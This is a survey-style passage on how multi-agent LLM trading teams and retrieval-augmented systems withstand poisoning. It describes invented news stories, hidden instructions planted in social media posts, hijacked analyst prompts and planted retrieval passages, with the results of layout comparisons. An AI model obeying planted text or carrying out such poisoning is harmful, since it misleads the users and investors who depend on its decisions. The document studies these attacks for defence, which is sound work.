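GPT-5's decisions on those two stocks, which Wang and Saxena read as a narrow case of resistance, may instead have come from the trader's instructions. The instructions describe selling mainly as a way to close a position. A model that followed them closely could treat the report of the chief executive's arrest as true and still hold, because it had nothing to sell.

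The fake panel is clearer evidence against the idea that more capable models are better at checking consistency. It changed GPT-5's decision in 9 of 15 runs (60%), although GPT-5 also had the real indicators. The exact rate is uncertain with so few runs, but a more advanced model cannot be relied on to notice a contradiction just because it has the data.

The aggregator team also relied on internal checking. Its analysts could compare the news with the indicators and with one another's reports, but none had a separate feed or a register where they could look up an arrest. The success of the invented sources showed that agreement within a single feed does not corroborate a story. Wang and Saxena recommend checking against separate feeds but did not test this.

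### Central reviewers outside finance

Research on other tasks also suggests that a central reviewer limits the spread of errors, though the errors studied were not planted headlines. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four team layouts on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming. The study kept the tools, prompts and computing budgets the same across layouts.

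Their best-known result is a measure of error amplification, which uses the text that agents produce to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It does not count wrong answers. A single agent scored 1, a team with a central coordinator scored 4.4, debate scored 7.8, and agents whose outputs went into the final answer without any comparison scored 17.2.

Actual success rates differed much less. The centrally coordinated teams completed 46.3% of tasks, the debating teams 47.7% and single agents 46.6%. Centrally coordinated teams therefore failed almost as often as single agents, and debating teams failed about 2% less often in relative terms. In the researchers' model of performance, which accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification measure had no significant effect (p = 0.658).

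Kim and colleagues' breakdown of errors is more useful here. The rate of logical contradictions was 12.3% to 18.7% in the baseline, 11.5% in debate and 9.1% under central coordination. The rate of failures to use information an agent had already received was 15.8% to 25.2% in the baseline, 11.2% in debate and 8.3% under central coordination. A reviewer can find both types of error by comparing the agents' work with the material the reviewer already has. They did not test an external source that was false but consistent with everything else.

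On the financial tasks, central coordination scored 63.1% and debate 60.9%, compared with 34.9% for single agents. These figures aren't directly comparable with Wang and Saxena's because the tasks and models differ. But layouts that perform alike on ordinary financial research may still respond very differently to a planted report, and a normal benchmark would not show this.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, came closer to testing bad inputs. They made one agent in a team produce subtle errors by rewriting its role or inserting mistakes into its messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging pairs of answers. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams (where agents only exchanged messages with one another) and 23.7% in chains.

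They credit the hierarchical result to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. One of their two hierarchical systems was a debate in which a judge gave the final answer, so discussion doesn't have to make a team fragile. But only one agent was faulty at a time, so the judge could compare that agent's answer with one from an agent that had received the correct task. If three analysts all read the same false headline, the aggregator would have no unaffected answer to compare with theirs.

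The size of the hierarchical advantage is uncertain. Only two systems represented each layout, and they also differed in their prompts and number of agents. In the flat and chain groups, one of the two systems handled only programming, the task that errors damaged most. The paper's conclusion also gives larger drops for the hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors.

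Huang and colleagues then added a reviewer that corrected messages, and they also told the other agents to challenge what they received. In a programming team, a faulty agent had reduced the score from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0%. This shows that review can be very effective when the error is visible in the work, as with a bug in code.

Even in programming, signs of credibility could mislead the agents. In one example, an agent noticed a bug, but the same bug passed as correct after someone added a comment saying it was fixed. All six systems had this weakness. Running the code would be better evidence than the comment. One system used an external compiler, which shows whether code can run, so mistakes that stopped the code from running did it little harm.

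Central review can also be a weakness when messages between agents are disrupted. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or damaged messages in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchical teams. This is almost the reverse of Huang and colleagues' ranking.

Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from the last transfer of evidence to the agent that checked it or made the decision. When that message was lost, their success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the other layouts, because the evidence could still reach the agent by another route. A central reviewer that depends on one message doesn't have another route. At earlier stages, the layouts differed by less than one point.

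Missing evidence was also hard to notice. When only part of a message arrived, 76.2% of the resulting failures produced no immediate warning, and the next agent continued as if the evidence were complete. Attempts to recover the evidence worked only when the fault had left an undamaged copy available by another route. Zhou and colleagues found that changing the model rescued far fewer failed runs than changing the layout did.

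## Analysts with separate sources, one of them poisoned

In Wang and Saxena's teams, every analyst read the feed that carried the false story. Many designs instead give each agent a separate source, such as prices, news or social media, so an attacker who poisons one source still has to get past agents that never read it. On a panel of three, the two analysts the attacker hasn't reached can outvote the third, but the architecture experiment in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* shows that whether they do depends heavily on their existing views.

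### Three analysts and four layouts

The team of market, social media and news analysts decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin and shares of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Each test covered 61 trading days from January to March 2026, for a total of 305 decisions. The researchers chose a period after the models' training data ends, so that data could not include the prices. In one version, GPT-4.1-mini served as the analysts and the larger GPT-4.1 made the final decision. In the other, a smaller and a larger Qwen3 model from Alibaba filled those roles, respectively.

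One team decides by majority vote. In each of the other three, a final agent makes the decision. It reads the analysts' original reports in the central team, their revised reports in the revision team, and findings passed along a line in the chain. The layouts build on the study by Kim and colleagues, but "decentralized" here means a team that takes a majority vote, whereas in that study it meant a team that debates.

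The researchers attacked one analyst at a time. For the news analyst, they replaced one article in ten with an invented story, such as record quarterly earnings or a missed earnings forecast. The invented articles kept the numerical sentiment scores of the articles they replaced, and a simple program could have checked for this mismatch. For the social media analyst, they kept the real Reddit posts but added a hidden block of instructions to one in ten. For the market analyst, they rewrote the agent's prompt so that it argued for a fixed outcome. This last attack gives the intruder control of an agent, which is a different problem from false input.

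Each attack had a target, either BUY or SELL. The success rate counts only the days on which the team would not have chosen the target anyway:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{days on which the clean decision is not the target and the attacked decision is}}{\text{days on which the clean decision is not the target}}$$

This is stricter than Wang and Saxena's measure, which counts any changed decision as a success. If a team would have bought Apple and a false report aimed at SELL makes it hold, the attack succeeds by Wang and Saxena's measure but fails by this one. The rates in the two papers are therefore not comparable, and a low rate here can leave out some real damage.

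| Attack success (%), GPT-4.1 / Qwen3 | Vote | Revision | Chain | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, towards SELL | 0.7 / 4.1 | 1.7 / 29.0 | 5.2 / 23.2 | 5.6 / 16.7 |
| Social media, towards SELL | 1.6 / 11.3 | 4.1 / 15.5 | 10.5 / 4.9 | 21.0 / 7.6 |
| Market analyst's prompt, towards SELL | 0.3 / 6.8 | 7.4 / 2.5 | 24.0 / 2.9 | 55.7 / 11.5 |
| News, towards BUY | 44.2 / 43.4 | 14.2 / 85.4 | 41.6 / 77.6 | 23.6 / 66.7 |
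| Social media, towards BUY | 51.2 / 68.6 | 28.1 / 85.7 | 44.8 / 65.5 | 33.2 / 86.0 |
| Market analyst's prompt, towards BUY | 9.5 / 68.2 | 45.1 / 40.4 | 57.8 / 51.8 | 61.6 / 93.9 |

*Results from* *Poisoning Agentic Alpha**.*

When the researchers reran the GPT-4.1 tests on 50 of the 305 cases, the rates from two runs differed by 4.2 points on average, so small gaps in the table mean little.

### Counting to two

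With GPT-4.1, the vote stopped almost every poisoned news attack aimed at SELL but let through 44.2% of those aimed at BUY. The channel, the share of false articles and the voting rule were the same in both cases.

Suppose the news analyst has read the invented articles and votes BUY. The attack needs one more vote. If neither honest analyst favours BUY, the false vote stands alone and the team does not buy. If one of them does, the team buys. If both do, the team would have bought anyway, so the day drops out of the count. Let $h$ be the share of the remaining days on which one honest analyst favours BUY, and $s$ the chance that the poisoned analyst votes BUY on such a day. As long as the honest votes stay put,

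$$\text{attack success rate}=h\,s$$

In this team $h$ was 44.6%, which limits what one poisoned channel can achieve. The observed 44.2% is almost at that limit. The social media attack reached 51.2%, but its limit can be higher because the honest pair in that case is the market analyst and the news analyst.

The attacks aimed at SELL had no such help. Without an attack, the voting team sold once in 305 decisions, so its honest analysts probably favoured SELL very rarely, and another analyst almost never joined a false SELL vote. About two of the 304 attempts through the news succeeded. The analysts' optimism stopped the rest, but it would also have stopped a genuine profit warning that appeared first in the news, because the other two analysts would still not have voted SELL.

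The results for single assets fit this account, because a team is easiest to push into buying a share that the models already tend to buy. Poisoned news aimed at BUY succeeded on 76% of days for Nvidia, 69% for Microsoft and 51% for Apple, but only 20% for Tesla and 8% for Bitcoin. With no attack, in a fuller version of the team in the same paper, GPT-4.1 chose to buy Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple on more than half of all days and Bitcoin on about a quarter, and it never chose to buy Tesla.

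With two of the three channels compromised, the success rate of the text attacks rose to 68.7%. Two votes are a majority, so the rate would be 100% if the poisoned analysts always voted for the target. If the attack still succeeded on every day that poisoned news alone had won, the second channel added 24.5 points out of a possible 55.8, so the attack won fewer than half of the days on which it had previously failed. The analysts still read mostly genuine material, and a few invented articles often weren't enough to persuade them on days when nothing else looked promising. On days when one honest analyst favoured BUY, the genuine news was probably better too, which would explain why the poisoned analyst nearly always voted the same way.

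Taking over two analysts' prompts raised the rate only from 9.5% to 12.9%. Controlling a majority helps an attacker little if those agents don't reliably vote as intended.

### Honest analysts who disagree

The threshold of two out of three therefore assumes that the honest analysts agree with each other. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) state the same assumption in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* for a more complex rule, which picks the response closest in meaning to a sufficiently large group of the others. They expect the rule to work when most agents in a group are honest and the honest responses resemble one another more than they resemble the attacker's.

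That is reasonable for several agents that have the same role and answer the same question, but much less natural for analysts with separate sources, who have different evidence and often ought to disagree. A rising price and a worrying news report can both be real. More varied sources make it harder for an attacker to reach most of the analysts, but they also make honest splits more common. When there is such a split, the attacker needs only one more vote instead of two.

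Requiring all three votes would close this gap for purchases, because one compromised analyst could complete a purchase only on days when both honest analysts also voted to buy. But the GPT-4.1 team reached a majority for a trade in only 12 of its 305 clean decisions, so under a stricter rule it would almost never trade. One compromised analyst could also block every sale.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) shows this second weakness in groups that have to reach agreement. The researchers added one to four dishonest agents to eight honest ones in a task with nothing at stake. The groups rarely settled on an invalid value, but the dishonest agents often kept them from settling on any value. Groups without dishonest agents also frequently ran out of time, and larger groups did worse. The researchers tried only one dishonest strategy. Whether failure to agree is safe depends on what happens next.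 For a trading team, it usually means holding, which protects against a false reason to buy but does harm when there is a true reason to sell.

### No layout was best throughout

The vote was the worst of the four layouts when the attacker could only plant text and wanted the GPT-4.1 team to buy. It averaged 47.7% over the news and social media attacks, compared with 43.2% for the chain, 28.4% for the central team and 21.2% for the revision team. The vote did much better when the attacker had taken over the market analyst, because a deciding agent often followed that analyst's report, while the other two voters ignored it.

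Revision worked well with GPT-4.1, a better result for discussion than Wang and Saxena's debate produced. In this team, two of the three analysts had clean sources to draw on when they read the poisoned report. But with Qwen3, revision seems to have spread the false report. Poisoned news meant to produce a SELL decision succeeded on 29.0% of days in the revision team, compared with 16.7% in the central team, where the analysts never read one another's work.

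Qwen3's results were less consistent overall. Its teams already chose BUY on most days, which left only 45 to 106 days per layout on which an attack aimed at BUY could succeed, so each day shifts those success rates by about 1 to 2 percentage points. In two layouts, rewriting the market analyst's prompt to favour BUY made the team buy less often. The vote was also lopsided with Qwen3, as poisoned news succeeded on 4.1% of days towards SELL and 43.4% towards BUY.

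The layouts are also hard to compare because different models make their final decisions. The voting team has no deciding agent, so its decisions come only from the smaller analyst model, while the other layouts end with the larger model, GPT-4.1. A vote among three copies of GPT-4.1 might split less often, or split differently.

The researchers propose a score for how much of a false report each layout should preserve: $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of times the team combines reports before the decision, or 0 for a vote. The central team scores 1, the chain 0.5 and the revision team 0.33. The score assumes that each combination dilutes a false report and that a vote discards it. The researchers devised it after the experiment and present it only as a rule of thumb. Averaged over all attacks, the four layouts roughly follow the score, with correlations of 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for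 Qwen3. But four points can correlate strongly by chance, and over 240 combinations of model, layout, attack, direction and asset the rank correlation was only 0.18. Both assumptions failed with poisoned news, where the false report completed majorities for the attacker in the GPT-4.1 vote and revision amplified it in the Qwen3 team.

### The comparison with a single agent

Every layout resisted attacks aimed at BUY better than a single agent that received the same inputs. Across the three attacks, the attack success rate with GPT-4.1 was 29.1% to 48.1% against the teams and 70.2% against the single agent. With Qwen3, it was 60.1% to 82.2% against the teams and 87.9% against the single agent.

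These averages include the attack on an agent's prompt, which flatters the teams. In a team, that attack captures one analyst out of three. A single agent has no colleagues, so the attacker presumably captures the whole system. The size of this advantage is unknown, but it has a limit, because the prompt attack cannot have succeeded more than 100% of the time. If it did succeed every time against the single GPT-4.1 agent, the two text attacks must have averaged

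$$\frac{3\times70.2-100}{2}=55.3\%$$

to produce the overall figure. If it succeeded less often, they averaged more. Even the voting team, at 47.7%, stayed below that. The teams' advantage with GPT-4.1 therefore holds for planted text alone, although for the vote it may be as small as eight points. For Qwen3 the same calculation gives the single agent at least 81.9%. The revision team's average on the text attacks was 85.6%, so it may have been no better than one agent.

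The single agent also saw the clean channels but still did worse, so access to clean evidence can't fully explain the teams' advantage. Dividing the work limits one channel's influence on the final decision, because the planted text reaches that decision only through one analyst's report or vote.

### Why the best clean returns disappeared

The researchers also measured the financial returns from the decisions. Without an attack, the GPT-4.1 voting team beat buying and holding each asset by 12.3 percentage points on average, the best result of the four layouts. It also lost the most ground under attack. Attacks aimed at producing BUY decisions cut its lead to 0.3 points when they came through the news and turned it into a 0.1-point deficit when they came through social media. The central team's lead fell from 5.4 points to 1.4 with the news attack and 3.9 with the social media attack.

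The voting team's large clean lead most likely came from holding cash while prices fell, so it is poor evidence that three voting analysts are good traders or that performance trades off against safety. In the simulation, the account starts in cash. A BUY puts all of it into the asset, a SELL takes all of it out, and a HOLD changes nothing. The team held on 293 of its 305 clean decisions, so its accounts must have sat in cash for much of the quarter. An account in cash beats buying and keeping the asset by exactly as much as the asset falls.

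The same rules explain the loss, because one successful attack was enough to put the whole account into the asset, and the team almost never voted to sell. The attacked team therefore earned about as much as it would have by buying and holding. The central team had chosen SELL on 34 of its 304 clean decisions, so it had more chances to get out of a bad purchase. Success rates count every changed day equally, but when a team seldom sells, the first false purchase may cause nearly all of the loss.

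### Random posts and one-sided posts

A vote records a shift in an analyst's view only if the shift is large enough to change the vote to BUY or SELL. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far beliefs moved at each stage. The basic team has three analysts, one each for social media, news and company accounts. A coordinator, acting as the aggregator, combines their reports into a forecast, and a risk controller and an executor turn it into trades. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the team traded Apple shares during November 2021. Only the social media analyst received planted posts.

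Their belief-shift score is the average difference between the forecasts an agent makes with and without the attack:

$$\text{BSS}=\frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f^{\text{attack}}_{i,t}-f^{\text{clean}}_{i,t}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of decision times, $N$ is the number of assets (one here) and $f_{i,t}$ is the forecast for asset $i$ at time $t$. A negative score means the attack made the agent more pessimistic. The score is in the units of the forecasts, so it is useful mainly for comparing agents and layouts.

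One attacker wrote posts that were bullish or bearish at random, and the other wrote only strongly bearish ones. Sua and colleagues varied the attacker's share of the posts the analyst read, from 15% to 75%.

Random fake posts did no measurable financial harm, even when they made up three quarters of the posts. Returns over the month were 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points higher than without the attack. Bearish fake posts lowered returns by 0.6 points when they made up 15% of the posts, 3.2 points at 30% and 4.4 points at 75%.

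Contradictory falsehoods largely cancel out as a single agent reads them, before anyone votes or debates, which is how noise differs from a corrupted source. The researchers tried the random attack only on the basic team, so the result doesn't show that having several agents made it harmless.

The belief-shift score can also hide the effect of random posts, so the returns are better evidence here. If the posts raised the forecast by 1 on ten days and lowered it by 1 on ten others, the score would be 0, even though the forecast changed every day. Equal numbers of bullish and bearish posts are also not necessarily neutral to a model. Random posts made the GPT-4o-mini analyst somewhat more optimistic, with scores from +0.08 to +0.28, and the coordinator slightly more optimistic still. In a repeat of the test with Qwen2.5-7B, they made the analyst more pessimistic.

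*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives independent support for the contrast, using a simulated market. The simulation mixed LLM traders with traders that placed random orders, and measured how far the price strayed from the asset's true value. Every LLM trader read eight comments per round. When the comments pointed in different directions, markets with Claude or Gemini traders tracked the true value better than a market with only random traders. When all eight comments claimed that the traders' estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high, the average error in a market of only LLM traders was five to seven times that in a market of only random traders.

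In the market with mixed comments, every trade moved the price towards the true value. With one-sided comments, that share fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three models. But the two sets of comments differed in more than direction. The one-sided comments were attacks on the figure the traders relied on, with instructions to use a lower one, while the mixed comments were vague remarks about earnings and analysts' worries. Random claims about that figure would have made a fairer comparison.

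### What the coordinator let through

When 15% of the posts were fake and bearish, the social media analyst's forecast fell by 0.78 and the coordinator's by 0.41. The coordinator also read two reports from analysts with clean sources, which reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it.

About half of the analyst's shift reached the coordinator's forecast. A simple average of the three forecasts would have passed on a third of it, or 0.26, if the other two had not moved. As the share of fake posts rose to 75%, the analyst's shift grew to 1.41 and the coordinator's to 0.59, and between 42% and 53% got through at every level. A coordinator can give an alarming report more weight than its share of the evidence justifies, and a fixed average would have protected better in this case.

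Sua and colleagues tested the same bearish posts on other layouts. In one, a single agent read all the material and made the decision. In another, called a wide team, two coordinators exchanged views before a final agent merged their views. The researchers also designed two layouts as defences. In the bull and bear design, one coordinator looked only for reasons to buy and the other only for reasons to sell. In the pairwise design, three coordinators each focused on two of the three channels, and the final agent was told to favour views that agreed and discount outliers.

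| Layout | Shift in final forecast at 15 / 45 / 75% fake posts | Change in return (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.15 / −1.42 / −1.39 | −5.2 / −5.7 / −5.4 |
| One coordinator | −0.41 / −0.54 / −0.59 | −0.6 / −3.6 / −4.4 |
| Two coordinators | −0.28 / −0.47 / −0.48 | −0.3 / −2.2 / −1.4 |
| Bull and bear | −0.40 / −0.56 / −0.59 | −0.5 / −0.1 / −1.3 |
| Pairwise | −0.31 / −0.41 / −0.40 | +0.1 / −1.1 / −0.8 |

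*Results from Sua and colleagues for GPT-4o-mini and consistently bearish posts.*

The single agent did worst by a wide margin. At 15% fake posts, its forecast moved further than that of the basic team's social media analyst, which read only the posts. The news and company accounts in the single agent's prompt gave it no visible protection. The single agent was also the easiest to mislead in the GPT-4.1 results.

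The bull and bear design left the final forecast about as distorted as the ordinary coordinator did, but lost much less money. The final agent's forecast moved much further than either specialist's (0.40, compared with 0.14 for the bull and 0.04 for the bear), so splitting the argument did little to keep the falsehood out of the final forecast. The losses may have been smaller because the team takes smaller positions whenever its specialists disagree, as they are bound to. On one day that the researchers traced in detail, the bull stayed positive, the bear turned negative and the team ended up near neutral. The same caution could equally limit the response to true bad news.

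In the pairwise design, one coordinator's forecast moved by only 0.03 on average, almost certainly the one that concentrated on news and company accounts. The researchers credit the final agent with discounting extreme views, but at the lower levels of poisoning, simply averaging the coordinators' shifts explains the GPT-4o-mini result just as well. At 15% fake posts, the three coordinators' shifts averaged 0.307, and the final shift was 0.314. At 75%, the final shift was somewhat smaller than the average, at 0.40 against 0.47, and Qwen2.5-7B's final shift was also smaller than its average.

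Each coordinator reads a different pair of the three channels, so one poisoned channel reaches two of the three coordinators. Those two therefore agree with each other, and the only coordinator with clean evidence is the outlier. If the final agent had applied its instructions more strictly and consistently rewarded agreement, it would have discarded the only view the attack had not affected. A majority vote among the coordinators would fail in the same way, although a vote among the original three analysts would have had two clean voters.

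### How far one month of Apple shares can go

The researchers also ran the bearish attack on TradingAgents, the design behind the Apple log. Its social media analyst shifted by 0.79 to 1.37, but the final forecast shifted by only 0.15 to 0.25, the least of any design with GPT-4o-mini. Returns still fell by about two points at almost every level of fake posts. At 15% fake posts, the drop was more than three times that of the basic team, whose forecast had moved further. A small shift in the forecast can still cause a large loss, depending on how the team turns forecasts into trades.

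The Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by its volatility, rose under attack for TradingAgents and for both defensive designs in most tests with GPT-4o-mini, but this is not evidence that the poisoning helped. The researchers attribute the rise for TradingAgents to smaller price swings in a more cautious portfolio, and they warn that annualised ratios from a single month are unstable.

All these figures come from one stock in one month. With Qwen2.5-7B, the single agent again did worst and both defensive designs again had small losses, so the ordering doesn't depend on one model. But both models are small. They were also released years after November 2021, so they may have learned from their training data how Apple's shares did. The tests on 2026 prices avoid this problem. The attacker's posts followed a fixed script, and the researchers assumed the posts would get past any filter.

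Sua and colleagues argue that testing more stocks or months would mainly make the estimates more precise, without changing how the falsehood spreads. The results across assets in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* give reason to doubt this. With the same poisoned news, model and voting rule, the attack's success rate ranged from 8% for Bitcoin to 76% for Nvidia, because the honest analysts started from different opinions.

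What counts as damage also depends on the month chosen. A team that trades on bearish posts loses money when the share rises. In a long decline, as the researchers acknowledge, a one-sided negative story can match the facts. A coordinator that discounts every alarming report from one channel by half would then be slow to sell.

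## Voting over retrieved documents, some of them planted

In the trading teams, one poisoned channel could corrupt one vote in three. When a system answers questions from documents, each document can have its own voter, so a single planted document corrupts perhaps one vote in ten.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives an LLM facts that it did not learn in training. A program searches the web or a company's own files for the passages that best match a question, and the LLM writes an answer with those passages in its prompt. Retrieval poisoning means planting passages in those sources for the search to find, which an attacker can do without access to the model.

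Usually, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, and nothing limits how much one passage can sway the answer. A passage may contain an instruction that the model follows, or a confident false claim that outweighs several less striking true ones. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *RAG-Stress* (2026), two small models appeared to rely more on an altered passage when the prompt told them to put the documents above their own knowledge.

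### One answer per passage

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed an "isolate-then-aggregate" defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The LLM answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, and a fixed rule combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore change only the answer drawn from it, whatever it contains.

With multiple-choice questions, the rule can be a majority vote, and the protection follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the winning answer has $a$ votes, the runner-up has $b$, and an attacker replaces $k$ of the passages. At worst, every replaced passage had supported the winner and its replacement supports the runner-up. The winner then has $a-k$ votes and the runner-up $b+k$, so the winner stands if

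$$a-k>b+k,\quad\text{that is,}\quad a-b>2k$$

Suppose six of ten retrieved passages support one answer, two support another and two support neither, so the first answer leads by four votes. If an attacker replaces one passage, the vote is at worst five to three and the first answer still wins. If the attacker replaces two, the vote may be tied at four to four, so the guarantee covers only one replaced passage.

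An attacker who can only add passages is weaker, because each new passage pushes the lowest-ranked one out of the top ten and the attacker cannot choose which passage that is. The winner then needs a lead of more than $k$ among the remaining passages. If the two unhelpful passages ranked last, two planted ones would replace them and the vote would be six to four at worst.

The guarantee protects the winning answer whether or not that answer is correct. It also depends on agreement among the honest passages, just as the threshold for the three analysts depended on agreement. Xiang and colleagues add that useful honest passages must outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person could not find the answer from the passages alone.

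Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and drops the rare ones. The LLM then answers from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. Another version adds up the probabilities that the LLM assigns to each possible next token across its separate readings of the passages, and normally picks the token with the highest total.

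### What the separate readings cost and save

The main tests used ten passages from Google Search, one of them planted. The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 100 questions about recent news. Without documents, the model got only 8% right, so it could rarely answer from memory.

| Mistral-7B, news questions (%) | Right, no attack | Planted instruction: right / attacker's answer | Fabricated evidence: right / attacker's answer |
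|---|---|---|---|
| All passages together | 69 | 5 / 66 | 16 / 80 |
| Separate, pooled keywords | 71 | 72 / 15 | 72 / 15 |
| Separate, pooled probabilities | 62 | 57 / 5 | 56 / 11 |

*Results from Xiang and colleagues.*

Pooling keywords did not lower this model's accuracy on clean data, but it lowered GPT-3.5's from 65.4% to 56.4%. The 15% of attacks that still succeeded may be partly due to the rule for keeping keywords. The method kept a keyword if it appeared in at least three answers or a fifth of the answers given, whichever was fewer. When five or fewer passages produced an answer, a word that appeared only in the planted passage's answer could therefore be kept.

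These attack figures cover two known kinds of attack. Xiang and colleagues also proved that, whatever the planted passage contains, the answer stays right on 38% of the questions using keywords and 37% using probabilities. The provable figures were higher for multiple-choice questions, because a vote is easier to analyse. For Mistral, the figure was 71% if the attacker added one passage and 59% if the attacker could rewrite any one of the ten, compared with 81% accuracy when nothing was planted. It was still above 50% with three added passages. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as when the model read all the passages together, a moderate increase because each call handles only a short text.

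Reading the documents separately is a bigger drawback when no single document contains the answer. Suppose the question is where the buyer of a company has its headquarters. One passage names the buyer and another gives the buyer's address. A model that sees only one of them can't answer, so all ten voters may abstain even though the documents together contain the answer.

RobustRAG can put neighbouring passages into groups and take one answer per group. Groups of three removed the seven-point loss on clean data in the bottom row of the table, but they also weakened the guarantee. Ten passages make only four groups, three of three passages and one of a single passage, so an answer is sure to survive one corrupted group only if it wins by at least three votes to nil. Grouping doesn't reliably solve the headquarters question, because the two necessary passages fall into the same group only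 one time in five if their ranks are random. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and leave this to future work.

### Agents that each defend one document

A vote also discards valid minority answers. Michael Jordan the basketball player was born in 1963 and the computer scientist of the same name in 1956, so a good reply to "When was Michael Jordan born?" gives both answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a debate called MADAM-RAG for such questions.

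Each agent is a copy of the same LLM and receives one document. In the first round, it answers from that document alone. An aggregator reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. Each agent then reads the aggregator's text and may revise its answer. This continues for up to three rounds or until no agent changes its answer.

Wang and colleagues tested it on three sets of questions. FaithEval has one right answer per question and documents with subtle false changes, while AmbigDocs has several right answers per question and no planted errors. Wang and colleagues built the third set, RAMDocs, to combine both problems. Its 500 questions have 5.5 documents each on average, of which 3.8 support a right answer, 0.6 support a false one and 1.1 are irrelevant. A reply counted as correct only if it contained every right answer and no false one.

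| Fully correct (%) | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B: no documents / read together / debate | 26.7 / 27.3 / 43.1 | 4.3 / 54.2 / 58.2 | 5.8 / 32.6 / 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B: no documents / read together / debate | 26.4 / 38.5 / 57.7 | 1.8 / 41.2 / 52.7 | 4.2 / 20.6 / 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini: no documents / read together / debate | 31.0 / 21.0 / 38.5 | 1.0 / 51.5 / 63.0 | 2.5 / 25.0 / 28.0 |

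*Results from Wang and colleagues.*

Debate beat a joint reading of the documents in all nine comparisons. On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini did worse with the documents than without them, and debate reversed that loss. The gains were much smaller on the mixed set, where Llama improved by 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500.

Most of Llama's gain on FaithEval came before the agents had read anything from one another. One round with the aggregator scored 37.8%, 10.5 points above the joint reading, and the later rounds added 5.3. The experiment has no plain vote over the separate answers, so it doesn't show that debate beats isolate-then-aggregate. Wang and colleagues credit the aggregator with 19 points, but they compared it with a reply that joined all the agents' answers, which fails whenever a single agent still holds a false answer.

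In principle, agents in a discussion can use evidence that a vote would leave out. In the Jordan example, a false document gives the player's birth year as 1998. Another document mentions no birth year but places him in a championship team in 1982, which rules out 1998. The agent with that document would abstain from a vote, but in a discussion it could point out the contradiction. However, the sample explanation in the aggregator's prompt presents the 1963 document as correct without mentioning this contradiction.

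Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two right answers, each backed by one document, and added one, two or three documents supporting a false answer. As false documents were added, accuracy fell by 46% both for a joint reading and for Astute RAG, an earlier method that compares the documents with the model's own knowledge. Debate also lost accuracy but stayed ahead at every level. A plain vote would have picked the false answer once two documents supported it, so the agents and aggregator must have used something other than the count. They probably relied partly on memory, since the models knew more than a quarter of the FaithEval answers without any documents, but memory would not help with news that broke after the models were trained.

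Reading documents separately also depends on extracting the right claim from each one. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) applied a related pipeline to conflicting Chinese and English documents. The pipeline did better than reading all the documents together in a single pass when they followed a template, but worse once the researchers made the text more natural.

### Ten pages, four sources

Both designs treat each document as independent evidence. Suppose a system retrieves ten documents. Five are newspaper reprints of the same false news agency report, three are by reporters who made their own enquiries and found it wrong, and two say nothing useful. Reading each document separately gives five votes to three for the false report, while counting one vote per source would give three to one against it.

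The arithmetic of the guarantee is still correct here, but $k$ is five when five honest newspapers reprint one false story. Xiang and colleagues expect $k$ to be small in web search because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top-ranked sites, but the attacker doesn't have to control these newspapers. In a debate, five agents would defend the story, each citing its own document as evidence.

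News outlets often run copied articles. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies at other outlets. Their program split the start of each article into overlapping five-word runs and linked two articles if they shared enough of them. It linked 18.9% of the articles to another outlet. The true share of copied articles is probably higher, because the sample held only 28% of the collection and left out many matching articles. Among 150 linked pairs the researchers labelled, the most common causes were agency stories and sharing between papers with the same owner, and 27 pairs were false matches.

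They then tested whether models count copies of a report as confirmation. The claims were about invented people, so the models could rely only on the reports. The table shows the share of 80 false claims each model accepted.

| False claims accepted (%) | One report | Three copies | Three copies, labelled as one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
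| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

*Results from Metales and colleagues. Each copy or wording came from a different invented outlet.*

For the two small models, three copies of a report were far more convincing than one, and a note that all three came from one agency story made no significant difference. Llama accepted none of the claims when the three copies came from a single outlet, so it was responding to the number of outlet names. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording and accepted every claim that came in three different phrasings. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites Naphade's similar finding that paraphrased repetition can persuade a model more than distinct supporting documents do.

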